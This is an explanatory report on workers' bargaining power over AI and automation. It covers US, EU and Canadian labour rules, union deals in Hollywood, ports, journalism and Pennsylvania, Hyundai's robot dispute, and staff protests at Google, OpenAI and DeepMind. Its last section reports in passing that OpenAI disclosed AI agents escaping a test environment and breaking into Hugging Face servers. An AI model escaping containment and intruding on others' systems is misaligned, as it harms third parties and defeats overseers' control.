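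Whether an employer must bargain can depend on how the Board reads a vague clause. Suppose the insurer's contract lets it "change methods of work" but doesn't mention software. Since December 2024, the Board has required a clear and unmistakable waiver, so this clause probably wouldn't let the insurer introduce the scoring tool without bargaining. Under contract coverage, the standard the Board used from 2019 to 2024, the insurer would only have to show that the tool fell within the general scope of the clause. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the agency's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, wants to bring contract coverage back. Many unions agreed to their clauses before AI was a concern, so its return could reduce their influence more than any ruling specifically about AI.

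The NLRB has done little to clarify how its rules apply to AI. In 2022 its then general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, argued in a memo that intrusive monitoring and management by algorithm could illegally discourage workers from organising. Her acting successor withdrew the memo and many others in February 2025, citing a "backlog of cases" (Perkins Coie, 2026). The withdrawal changed the agency's priorities, not the law. In May 2025 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge accusing Llama Productions of using AI-generated voices in the video game *Fortnite* without bargaining. The charge, which is only an accusation, directly raised the question of replacing workers with AI.

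For most of 2025, the Board had too few members to decide cases. It regained a quorum in January 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB's Cemex Decision* (2026). By September it had a larger Republican majority and had begun to overturn precedents, as Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports. A change of president can therefore alter workers' rights over AI even if the technology and the statute stay the same.

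### Workers outside these rules

The National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect independent contractors or supervisors. A delivery driver whom a company classifies as a contractor has no right to bargain over the software that assigns deliveries, and contractors who negotiate their fees together may break competition law. Supervisors include people who use their own judgement to assign or discipline other employees. In 2006 the Board decided that some charge nurses, who assign colleagues to patients, were supervisors. So a hospital may have no duty to bargain with a charge nurse who acts on an AI system's alerts.

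Automation could also leave a larger share of the workforce without a legal right to collective bargaining. If the insurer replaces its claims handlers and keeps only their managers, nobody left in the department has that right.

A separate law covers federal employees. They may not strike, and in most agencies they may not bargain over pay. Each agency can choose whether to negotiate over the technology it uses. If it refuses, it must still bargain over how the technology affects its staff, though the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA) has held that this duty doesn't apply when the effect is trivial.

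In March 2025, President Trump removed even this right from most federal employees. He used a provision that lets a president exclude agencies that do national security work, and applied it to agencies as different as the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency. A second order in August added more agencies, including NASA. Unions sued, and federal judges in Washington and San Francisco blocked the March order in several agencies, but appeals courts let the government carry it out while the cases continued. In December 2025 the House of Representatives voted to restore the employees' rights. To become law, the bill also needs the Senate's approval and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

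Government employees kept their unions while private-sector unions shrank for decades. Many of them then lost their bargaining rights because of a presidential order, not because they had become easier to replace. This is evidence for the political explanation of union decline, and it shows that a right written into law isn't necessarily safer than one that depends on leverage.

### Rules in Europe

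European Union law relies less on bargaining. The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them, but it doesn't require them to negotiate. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that recruits staff, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour, or monitors and evaluates performance. The insurer's scoring tool would count as high-risk, but the AI agent probably wouldn't, because it assesses customers' claims rather than employees. The duty to inform was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment delayed it to December 2027 for employment systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

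Older EU rules give workers more say over AI agents. Since 2002, EU law has required most employers above a certain size to consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to lead to major changes in how work is organised. A separate directive requires consultation before large-scale redundancies. In both cases the employer must try to reach an agreement, but it can go ahead without one.

The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers companies that assign work through apps. They must explain their automated systems and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing them. The representatives may bring in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. A person, not an algorithm, must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms also may not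 process data about workers' emotional state. This ban limits deployment even when a platform could easily find other drivers, though it doesn't give workers a say.

Spain goes further than the AI Act in one respect. Since 2021, companies in every industry have had to tell works councils about the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm that affects working conditions, hiring or job retention. A council can therefore learn both that a company uses a scoring tool and how the tool reaches its results. This rule doesn't give the council a right to change how the tool works.

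A right to information can give workers only what their employer knows. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that a company that depends on another firm's proprietary system may be unable to inspect it fully. If the vendor won't reveal how its software ranks call handlers, the employer can't pass that information on.

### Canada's rules on technological change

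Canada, unusually, has rules written specifically for technology. Under the federal labour code, which covers industries such as banking, telecommunications and railways, an employer must give the union 120 days' notice of a technological change likely to affect a significant number of employees. The union then has 30 days to ask the labour board for permission to reopen negotiations. The employer can't make the change while the request is pending. If the board agrees, the employer has to wait until the two sides reach a deal or can legally begin a strike or lockout.

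The negotiations are about helping workers adjust, so formally this is effects bargaining. But the delay gives the union leverage before the employer has switched over. Canadian unions normally can't strike during a contract, and this is one of the few exceptions. The rule doesn't apply if the contract already has its own procedure for technological change. British Columbia has a weaker version, which requires 60 days' notice and an attempt to agree on an adjustment plan.

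If each set of rules covered the insurer's staff, they would have roughly these rights:

| Rule | AI agent replaces the department | AI tool scores the staff |
|---|---|---|
| United States, private employers | Effects bargaining; decision bargaining if the agent counts as a contractor | Decision bargaining, unless the contract waives it |
| United States, federal agencies not excluded | Effects bargaining | Effects bargaining |
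| EU AI Act | No right | Information |
| EU general consultation rules | Consultation | Consultation, if it changes work substantially |
| Platform Work Directive, platforms only | No specific right | Consultation |
| Spain's algorithm rule | No specific right | Information |
| Canada's federal labour code | Effects bargaining, with a delay | The same, if it affects enough employees |

None of these rules gives workers a veto like that of a German works council, which can block monitoring software by withholding its consent. The rules also tend to give workers less say over the AI agent than over the scoring tool, even though workers would lose their jobs to the agent.

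### How far practice differs from the text

Even when the law requires an employer to negotiate, enforcement can come too late to help workers. The union at Dubuque Packing complained in June 1981, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in its favour in 1993, more than ten years after the company had shut down both plants. The workers were entitled to back pay only up to the shutdown in October 1982. An employer that can replace a department with software in weeks may well accept the risk of losing such a case a decade later.

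The penalties are occasionally severe. AALRR's *NLRB Orders Restoration of Employer's Railcar Operations* describes a 2016 case in which the Board ordered a company to reopen a Tucson repair shop because it had closed the shop without bargaining. A similar order could make an insurer rehire its claims handlers. But in February 2026 the Board declined to make employers compensate workers for the bargaining they miss while their employer unlawfully refuses to recognise their union's election victory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026).

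Workers may also be afraid that they will lose a right if they use it. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* reports that a union of student workers at Stanford withdrew its request for recognition. Pursuing the request might have given the Board a chance to overturn a 2016 ruling that lets student workers at all private universities bargain.

A rule on technological change also does not guarantee that employers will negotiate over AI in general. Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, reports that employers have turned down unions across British Columbia. Faculty and staff at the British Columbia Institute of Technology wanted to add AI to their contract's existing language on technological change, set up a joint committee and have a person review AI decisions on hiring and discipline. The institute replied that AI was changing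 too fast for contract language. The union disagreed but had other priorities and settled without the clauses.

Employers may also agree to limits on AI that they have no legal duty to negotiate. Before the Supreme Court decided *Fibreboard* in 1964, it was unclear whether employers had to bargain over contracting out, but a government study had already found limits on it in 378 of 1,687 union contracts. Those unions had enough leverage to win the limits without a Supreme Court ruling that employers had to bargain over them.

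## What unions have won and lost in negotiations over AI

When a union contract mentions AI, it often regulates how the employer introduces a system rather than whether it may use one. Lisa Kresge, who studies union contracts at the University of California, Berkeley, described this focus on process in Technically's *Automation meets arbitration*. Workers want notice before a new system arrives, for example, and access to information about it. Other clauses go further, but each leaves the employer some way around it. Suppose the American insurer with 200 claims handlers signed all of the following:

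| Clause | What the insurer must do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the union before it introduces an AI system | Introduce the system anyway |
| Joint committee | Discuss the system with union representatives | Go ahead if they disagree, unless the contract sends disputes to an arbitrator |
| Human review | Have a person check the AI's work | Keep a few reviewers and cut the other jobs |
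| Consent and pay for digital copies | Get an employee's permission before it copies their voice or likeness | Use an AI voice that copies nobody |
| No layoffs due to AI | Keep its current staff | Leave posts empty when people quit |
| Ban on a technology | Do the work without it | Wait for the contract to expire |

### How common the clauses are

Kresge (2020) notes in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* that some early contracts let unions block a technology outright. She later reviewed more than 500 contracts for *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), an inventory of American contract clauses, and took provisions from more than 175 of them. That suggests that roughly a third of the contracts had useful provisions on technology. But the inventory covers every kind of technology, some of its clauses are much older than ChatGPT, and the 500 contracts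 may not be typical.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's early 2025 survey of 1,634 American union members gives a better idea of how common each kind of clause is, though only for software that monitors or manages staff. The results appear in Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Members most often said their contracts required notice (23%). Fewer said their employer had to explain how it would use the data (18%) or let them correct it (12%).

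Overall, 38% of members reported at least one such clause, but 42% didn't know whether they had one. If those who didn't know had these clauses as often as everyone else, the true share would be about two thirds. The clauses weren't mainly a response to recent AI, since 51% of members whose contract dated from 2021 or earlier reported at least one, compared with 36% of those with a contract from 2024 or 2025.

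Journalists' unions have been especially active on AI. *Union Bargaining Tables Are Writing America's Workplace AI Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that the NewsGuild-CWA, which represents many American journalists, has roughly 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. This count gives a promise to notify staff about AI the same weight as a limit on replacing them with it, so it can't measure how much say the journalists have.

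### Writers and actors

In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days and its actors for 118, partly over AI. The writers won a rule that AI-generated text doesn't count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio can't have a chatbot write a first draft and then pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. Studios also promised to disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer and not to force writers to use AI (The A.V. Club, *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*).

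The actors won the right to consent to, and be paid for, digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real performer. This right gives well-known actors a strong position, because nobody else can license the same face. But it doesn't cover synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying a specific person. Higher pay for replicas gives studios more reason to use synthetic performers instead.

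The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, tried to close that gap when it renewed its contract in 2026. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, producers state in the new agreement that they "do not intend" to use synthetic performers in human roles unless this would add "significant additional value". A producer who wants to use one has to make that case to the union, and perhaps to an arbitrator.

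Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects this to take about a month, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. He also thinks producers will struggle to show additional value, because a synthetic performer can do little that a replica can't. A month's delay is expensive for a producer who has already booked a soundstage and a crew. It would matter much less to one who planned a film around synthetic performers from the start, so the rule may have less effect as such films become easier to make.

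The writers added less in 2026. According to a summary by their union, the WGA, the new contract keeps all the protections from 2023. Studios must now also notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system that generates new material. The union can then request a discussion, including about payment, but the summary mentions no right to be paid.

The writers' main aim in 2026 was to rescue their health fund, and they secured at least $321 million in additional contributions over four years. They negotiated during what WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) calls an "industry contraction", which had reduced the number of writing jobs. Bargaining theory would predict that writers would win less when they had fewer jobs to go to, and that money for health care would leave less room for demands on AI.

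But the writers kept what they had won when they were stronger. A contract can preserve workers' say for some time after their leverage declines, because the employer has to bargain to remove an existing clause. It is less effective at extending that say to new uses of AI. The writers' contract runs until May 2030, and its terms on AI will normally stay the same until then, however much the technology improves.

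### Dockworkers and port automation

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have stricter limits than either Hollywood union has. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), closed the ports for three days in October 2024. Its contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports from Boston to Texas, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*, so a shipping company couldn't avoid the strike by sending cargo to the next port along the coast.

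The strike was short, but pay at the top of the scale will rise by 62% over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* describes the contract's rules on technology. An employer has to negotiate new technology locally, with a joint committee overseeing the process, and an arbitrator decides if the two sides can't agree. Each approval applies to only one terminal, so a company that wants the same equipment at another terminal in the same port has to negotiate again. The union can audit any technology after it is introduced. The contract also bars automation, AI and quantum computing from clerical work.

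An employer that breaks the contract may have to pay $10,000 a day into a fund for dockworkers. That equals the wages for about 20 eight-hour shifts at $63 an hour. If a forbidden machine replaced 50 shifts a day, the employer could pay the penalty and still save money, unless an arbitrator also ordered it to remove the machine.

Employers gained from the contract too. The head of the terminal operator Ports America said it separates automation from other technology that improves efficiency, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA members ratify 6 year contract with accommodations for technology*. Fortune (2025) reports that ports now have more leeway to modernise. Employers also won concessions on absenteeism. The union can close half the country's ports, but its president, Harold Daggett, still told members that they had to stop missing shifts because reliability was critical to their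 fight against automation.

The settlement published by the employers' association, USMX (2025), also keeps the terms of the 2018 contract except where it changes them, and those terms include a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. Outside that ban and the one on clerical work, an arbitrator can approve a machine the dockworkers oppose, so they don't have a veto. Until the contract expires on 30 September 2030, though, they have a neutral decision-maker and a process that slows employers down.

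### Journalists who enforced their contract

Workers can sometimes enforce a limit on AI without striking. About 260 journalists at the news organisation Politico and its energy publication, E&E News, have a contract that requires human oversight of what AI tools produce and 60 days' notice of new AI tools to allow for bargaining, according to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*.

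In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico's management had broken its union contract by launching two AI products without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). One product published AI-generated "Live Summaries" during the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. By the union's account, the arbitrator found that these summaries appeared prominently on the homepage without human editing (Ponsford, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*, 2025). The other product was a tool that wrote policy reports for paying subscribers.

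Politico later agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to the NewsGuild. The union says both products published obvious errors, so the result protected readers as well as journalists. But the ruling came about 15 months after the convention that the summaries covered, too late to affect that coverage. Politico can still introduce similar tools if it gives notice, bargains and has an editor check the output.

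The errors probably made it easier for Politico to give in. A publisher loses little by closing an unreliable product and may even protect its reputation. If the summaries had been as accurate as the journalists' own work, Politico would still have breached the contract, but management would have had more reason to fight over what happened next.

### A deal without a strike in Pennsylvania

In January 2024 Pennsylvania began testing ChatGPT with 175 state employees. Steve Catanese is president of SEIU Local 668, which represents about 10,000 state workers. He thought the technology could endanger their jobs and asked the state to negotiate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026). The state agreed, and in March 2025 the two sides announced a side letter, a binding agreement separate from the main contract.

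The letter requires people to oversee and review what generative AI produces. In *Bargaining Victory*, Miller and Conti-Cook (2025), who advised the union, write that the letter defines a public worker as a person and AI as a tool, and that it should outlast the current governor because it has no end date. A joint group of workers and managers also discusses how the state uses AI (Partnership on AI, *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*). In the group's first year, its caseworkers discussed how AI could help with their duties, and the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania says it used their ideas to improve its website for benefit applications.

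By August 2026 more than 3,000 employees were using AI, and the state said it hadn't eliminated any jobs as a result. This is weak evidence that the agreement protected jobs, because the state still used AI mainly for simple tasks, such as deciphering handwritten clemency applications. Human review costs little when a person would be doing the job anyway. If AI could assess benefit claims reliably, paying people to check each one would use up much of the savings.

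Human review also depends on how much training and time the reviewer has. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma asked in the Inquirer whether reviewers get enough training to spot subtle errors. A caseworker with five minutes per claim may approve almost everything the software recommends, and the state would still be following the rule.

The promise about jobs is harder to enforce than the rule on review. In a public letter, Governor Josh Shapiro wrote that the state would use AI to raise productivity and "not with the agenda of substituting" it for employees. If the state stopped filling vacancies, it could still say it never had that agenda. Catanese himself says the protections aren't "fully guaranteed forever", though he points out that almost no other public employees in the country have any.

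### Hyundai's robots

Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea asked for much more. In January 2026 Hyundai's parent group showed the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and said it would use such robots in factories from 2028. The union warned that "not a single robot" would enter the workplace without its agreement, according to ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). In June more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, and the robots were one of the main issues, The Korea Times (2026) reported.

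Each worker was on strike for 60 hours that summer, including the union's first full-day strike in ten years. Industry sources estimated that Hyundai lost production of 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about US$1.7 billion) in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

Hyundai Motor's union estimates that the deal is worth 40.84 million won, or about US$29,000, to each member this year, according to The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026). Hyundai also promised to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028 and dropped ten claims for damages against the union.

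Hyundai's union got almost nothing it could enforce on robots. The two sides agreed to discuss employment when Hyundai rolls out new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). Hyundai will also share information about new projects. The union had demanded a veto in January but settled in August for information and discussion, the two lowest levels of worker voice. By then, it had also accepted that Hyundai needs robots to stay competitive. The deal was approved by 62% of those who voted, according to the American edition of the Korean newspaper Herald Economy (2026).

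Bargaining theory may explain why a union with so much leverage won so little say. A veto over robots would be unusually expensive for Hyundai, because its group makes them and wants to use them throughout its factories, and news of the plan had pushed its shares to record highs. If a veto would have cost Hyundai more than it was worth to the workers, both sides did better by settling on higher pay. Members may also have seen the veto as less urgent because the first robots will go to a plant in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union doesn't represent the workers.

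The deal could still lead to more. The union will bargain again next year, before the robots are due in Georgia, and it has shown that it can stop production. But if robots later take over work in the Korean plants, strikes there will do less damage.

### Why employers want flexibility

Employers often refuse contract limits on AI because they don't know what it will be able to do. The British Columbia Institute of Technology gave this reason when it turned down its staff's request for contract language on AI. The argument has some merit, because an employer that accepts a limit for four years may give up uses that nobody has thought of yet. The union can't tell what the limit is worth either. But if the contract doesn't mention AI, the uncertainty remains, and the employer decides how to use AI while workers bear most of the risk.

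A contract can deal with uncertainty about future technology by setting up a procedure instead of a fixed rule. Pennsylvania's joint group can discuss new systems as they appear, and the dockworkers' contract requires a separate decision for each terminal. The institute's staff had proposed a similar joint committee, and the employer turned that down as well, so uncertainty may not have been its only reason for refusing.

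Port operators say American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. A ship bound for New York can't unload in Rotterdam, which weakens their argument, but slow ports can still raise costs for everyone who trades through them, and some cargo could go through Canada or the American West Coast. A limit on automation that covers a whole coast stops its ports from using automation to take cargo from each other, but they could still lose cargo to ports elsewhere.

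Safety can also be an argument against a union veto. Hyundai says its robots will mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). A union that blocked every robot would keep its members in some jobs that injure them. This is a good reason to let robots do those jobs, but not to deny workers a say over the rest.

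### What the winners had in common

The writers, actors and dockworkers could all do serious damage by striking, and their employers couldn't replace them quickly. The dockworkers could stop cargo from moving through the ports, and only the best-known actors themselves could license their faces. All three groups also negotiated with many employers at once, so a studio or port operator that accepted a limit on AI knew its closest competitors were accepting the same one.

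This fits the theory that workers get more say when they are hard to replace, as does a finding in Hertel-Fernandez's survey. Members whose union had prepared to strike during its last negotiations were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause on monitoring or automated management. The link remained after he allowed for differences between sectors and unions, though he doesn't claim that strike preparation caused the difference.

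But Hyundai's workers also had high union membership and an expensive strike, and they failed to win control over robots. Local 668 succeeded without a strike, perhaps because an elected governor has political reasons to keep a large union on his side. The Politico journalists relied on an arbitrator. Public sympathy may have helped them, since readers don't want reports full of errors either.

The cases make more sense if we consider what employers would have to give up, as well as how much leverage the workers had. Pennsylvania and Politico gave up little they valued at the time. The dockworkers, who had the most power to disrupt other businesses, won limits that required their employers to give up more. Hyundai's union also had a lot of power, but it asked for a veto over a technology central to its employer's plans. If this explanation is right, unions will find it harder to renew their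 limits as AI improves, even if the unions are no weaker. The writers' and dockworkers' contracts both expire in 2030, so negotiations that year will be a good test.

### The cases that don't make the news

These cases can't show how often unions succeed. Few private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and few of those who do could close a port or stop a film. A dispute over AI is also more likely to become known if the union wins. Suppose 1,000 unions ask for limits on AI and 100 get them. If the public hears about 80 of the wins and only 20 of the 900 refusals, 80% of the known cases are successes, although only 10% of the unions succeeded.

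The people who describe the successes often have a stake in them. Most of the public information about the Politico case comes from the journalists' union and its allies, and two union advisers wrote one of the accounts of the Pennsylvania deal. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and unions, chose the Pennsylvania deal and two European agreements for *These 3 agreements secured AI protections for 30000 union workers* because unions had won protections in them. Such case studies can show how a deal came about, but they leave out unions that used the same methods and failed.

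Selective reporting also makes it hard to tell which advantages help unions win. If most of the known winners had scarce skills, that might be because scarce skills help, or because reporters pay more attention to actors than to office clerks. Researchers would need to compare these winners with unions that had equally scarce skills and lost.

They could do this by taking every union contract that expires in a given year and recording what the union asked for on AI, what it offered in return and what it got. Kresge's review would be a good place to start, because it includes hundreds of contracts that contributed nothing to her inventory. But the text of a contract isn't enough. A contract may have no clause on AI because the employer refused one, the union traded it for higher pay, or nobody asked for one.

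## Who has a say when the decision concerns safety

Nurses, drivers and pilots are often the first to notice that an automated system is dangerous. In Scientific American's account of the sepsis alert in Nevada, the charge nurse wanted to give the patient intravenous fluids straight away. The patient's nurse, Adam Hart, refused because she had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys might not cope with so much fluid. A doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure. Hart's refusal changed one patient's treatment but gave him no say over how the hospital used the software.

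### Warnings from drivers, pilots and firefighters

Uber tested its driverless cars with two employees on board until late 2017, when it cut the crew to one. Some employees warned managers that one person would struggle to stay alert. In March 2018 a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Its operator was looking at a phone. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again. Prosecutors decided Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

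Pilots have much stronger unions, but those unions negotiate with airlines, which don't design the planes. In November 2018, a month after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, leaders of the American Airlines pilots' union pressed Boeing executives to act quickly on software that could push the plane's nose down, but the executives didn't want to rush a fix. Regulators around the world grounded the plane only after a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. The software was conventional automation, but a nurses' union would have the same problem with a company that sells AI to hospitals.

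San Francisco's firefighters worked for neither the robotaxi companies nor their regulators. By August 2023, their department had logged 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. California still let Waymo and Cruise expand their robotaxi services. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's motor vehicle department asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

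Pilots did better when they lobbied lawmakers. In 2018 Congress dropped a plan for research into single-pilot cargo flights after pilots' unions campaigned against it. The unions were protecting jobs, but they also had a good safety argument. In 2025 the European Union's aviation regulator concluded that it couldn't show that having one pilot at the controls during the cruise was as safe as having two.

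These cases may make frontline workers look more reliable than they are. After a disaster, investigators search for warnings that managers ignored, but nobody keeps a list of warnings about systems that turned out to be safe.

### Do workers with representatives have fewer accidents?

Injury statistics avoid that problem because they include workplaces where nothing newsworthy happened. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared unionised American underground coal mines with comparable non-union ones from 1993 to 2010. The unionised mines had 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83% fewer deaths. They also reported more injuries in total, probably because union members were more willing to report minor ones. A hospital where nurses can speak freely might record more AI errors than other hospitals and still be safer.

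Unionised mines may differ from other mines in ways that Morantz couldn't measure. Sojourner and Yang's *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (2022) therefore compares workplaces where a union narrowly won its election with those where it narrowly lost. Where the union won, government safety inspectors visited more often and imposed larger penalties. So unions may improve safety partly by helping to enforce existing rules. That help would be less useful for AI systems that no rule covers.

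Worker representation may protect the public too. Dean, McCallum and colleagues (2022) found that COVID-19 deaths among residents were about 11% lower in unionised American nursing homes than in non-union ones, after adjusting for differences between the homes. None of this research concerned AI, and nobody seems to have tested whether AI systems cause fewer accidents where workers have representatives.

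### Driverless cars and drivers' jobs

Workers can also oppose a machine that is safer than they are. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had compared more than 270 million driverless miles with the record of human drivers and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries.

In 2025 the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, supported a proposal in Boston to require a human safety operator in every driverless car. A robotaxi company would then have to pay for an operator as well as the technology, and would probably stay out of the city. People in Boston would keep riding with human drivers and, if Waymo's figure is right, suffer more injuries.

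Waymo did this analysis itself, and an average can hide rare but serious failures. Days before Fortune's report, California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction. But even if the true reduction were half as large, keeping the cars off the road would lead to many more injuries.

The Teamsters' demand made more sense when driverless cars were new. An operator who is paying attention can catch the mistakes of an untested car, as Uber's employees understood. Once a company has good evidence that its cars are safer without an operator, the same rule mainly protects jobs. A union that negotiates a safety rule can agree in advance on what evidence would end the rule.

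The public can't rely on workers and employers to agree on the right limits. In the earlier triage example, nurses and managers rejected a limit that was worth having, and drivers and a taxi company could make the opposite mistake by agreeing to a limit that does more harm than good. If a ban on driverless cars were worth 12 to the drivers and cost the company 8, both could gain from agreeing to it, even if the resulting injuries to passengers and pedestrians amounted to a loss of 20.

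### Staff protests at Google and OpenAI

Engineers and researchers who build AI can object before anybody uses it, and in 2018 they seemed to have a lot of leverage. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Google also pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but removed that pledge in February 2025, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

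OpenAI's staff had even more success in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Of 770 employees, 738 signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board rehired him and resigned. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they had an excellent alternative, and their departure would have left OpenAI with almost no staff. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors left.

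OpenAI's staff used their leverage to defeat a board whose formal duty was to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. People dispute whether Altman's return made the company less safe, but the episode shows that powerful employees don't necessarily use their power for safety.

Google's staff tried again in April 2026, when the company was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks. They warned in a letter that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Close to 600 people signed at first, and later about 1,000. Google still signed a deal that allows its AI to be used for "any lawful purpose". Under the contract, the Pentagon should not use the technology for domestic mass surveillance,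 or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that Google can't enforce these limits.

One explanation is that the staff had become easier to replace. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs and says companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. But she also says Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder to organise. Some employees didn't know about the deal. Signatories made up about 5% of the workforce in 2018 and roughly 0.5% in 2026.

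Google also had more to lose by giving in to its staff in 2026 than in 2018, when it risked losing one contract. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, so Google could expect retaliation too. The staff's defeat is therefore consistent with AI having weakened them, but doesn't show that it did.

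A handful of protests can show that staff are able to change a major decision, and that they can lose that ability at the same company within eight years. So few cases can't show how often staff succeed. Employees usually write open letters after ordinary discussion has failed. If an engineer persuades a manager to delay an unsafe product, nobody outside the company hears about it. Public protests may therefore understate how much influence staff have.

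### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Some employees at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, want a union so that they no longer have to rely on open letters. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body.

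By 1 December, DeepMind's London staff were about to vote on a union that would represent 1,200 people (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). Organisers want employees to be able to refuse work for ethical reasons, such as work on technology that lets armies automate killing. Google says the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

The law appears to favour Google. When a British union wins recognition through the legal procedure, the employer has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for negotiation on those three subjects. A union could still press for more, but British law protects strikes only if they are mainly about employment matters. A right to refuse certain projects is probably easier to present as a term of employment than a demand that Google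 cancel a military contract.

A change in the law has already made recruiting easier. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces. AI can't weaken this right by making staff easier to replace, though the right only helps a union if employees want to join.

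Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who took part in the union campaign, resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she left over existing military contracts rather than fears of a future AI catastrophe. She publicly broke a contract clause that barred her from criticising Google for life. Within weeks an executive told British staff that Google wouldn't enforce the clause against former employees, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. Liguori won her colleagues more freedom to speak, but the military contracts remained in place.

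### Dismissals and resignations

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was about which outsiders safety staff may talk to. In July the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

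OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. The researchers say he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

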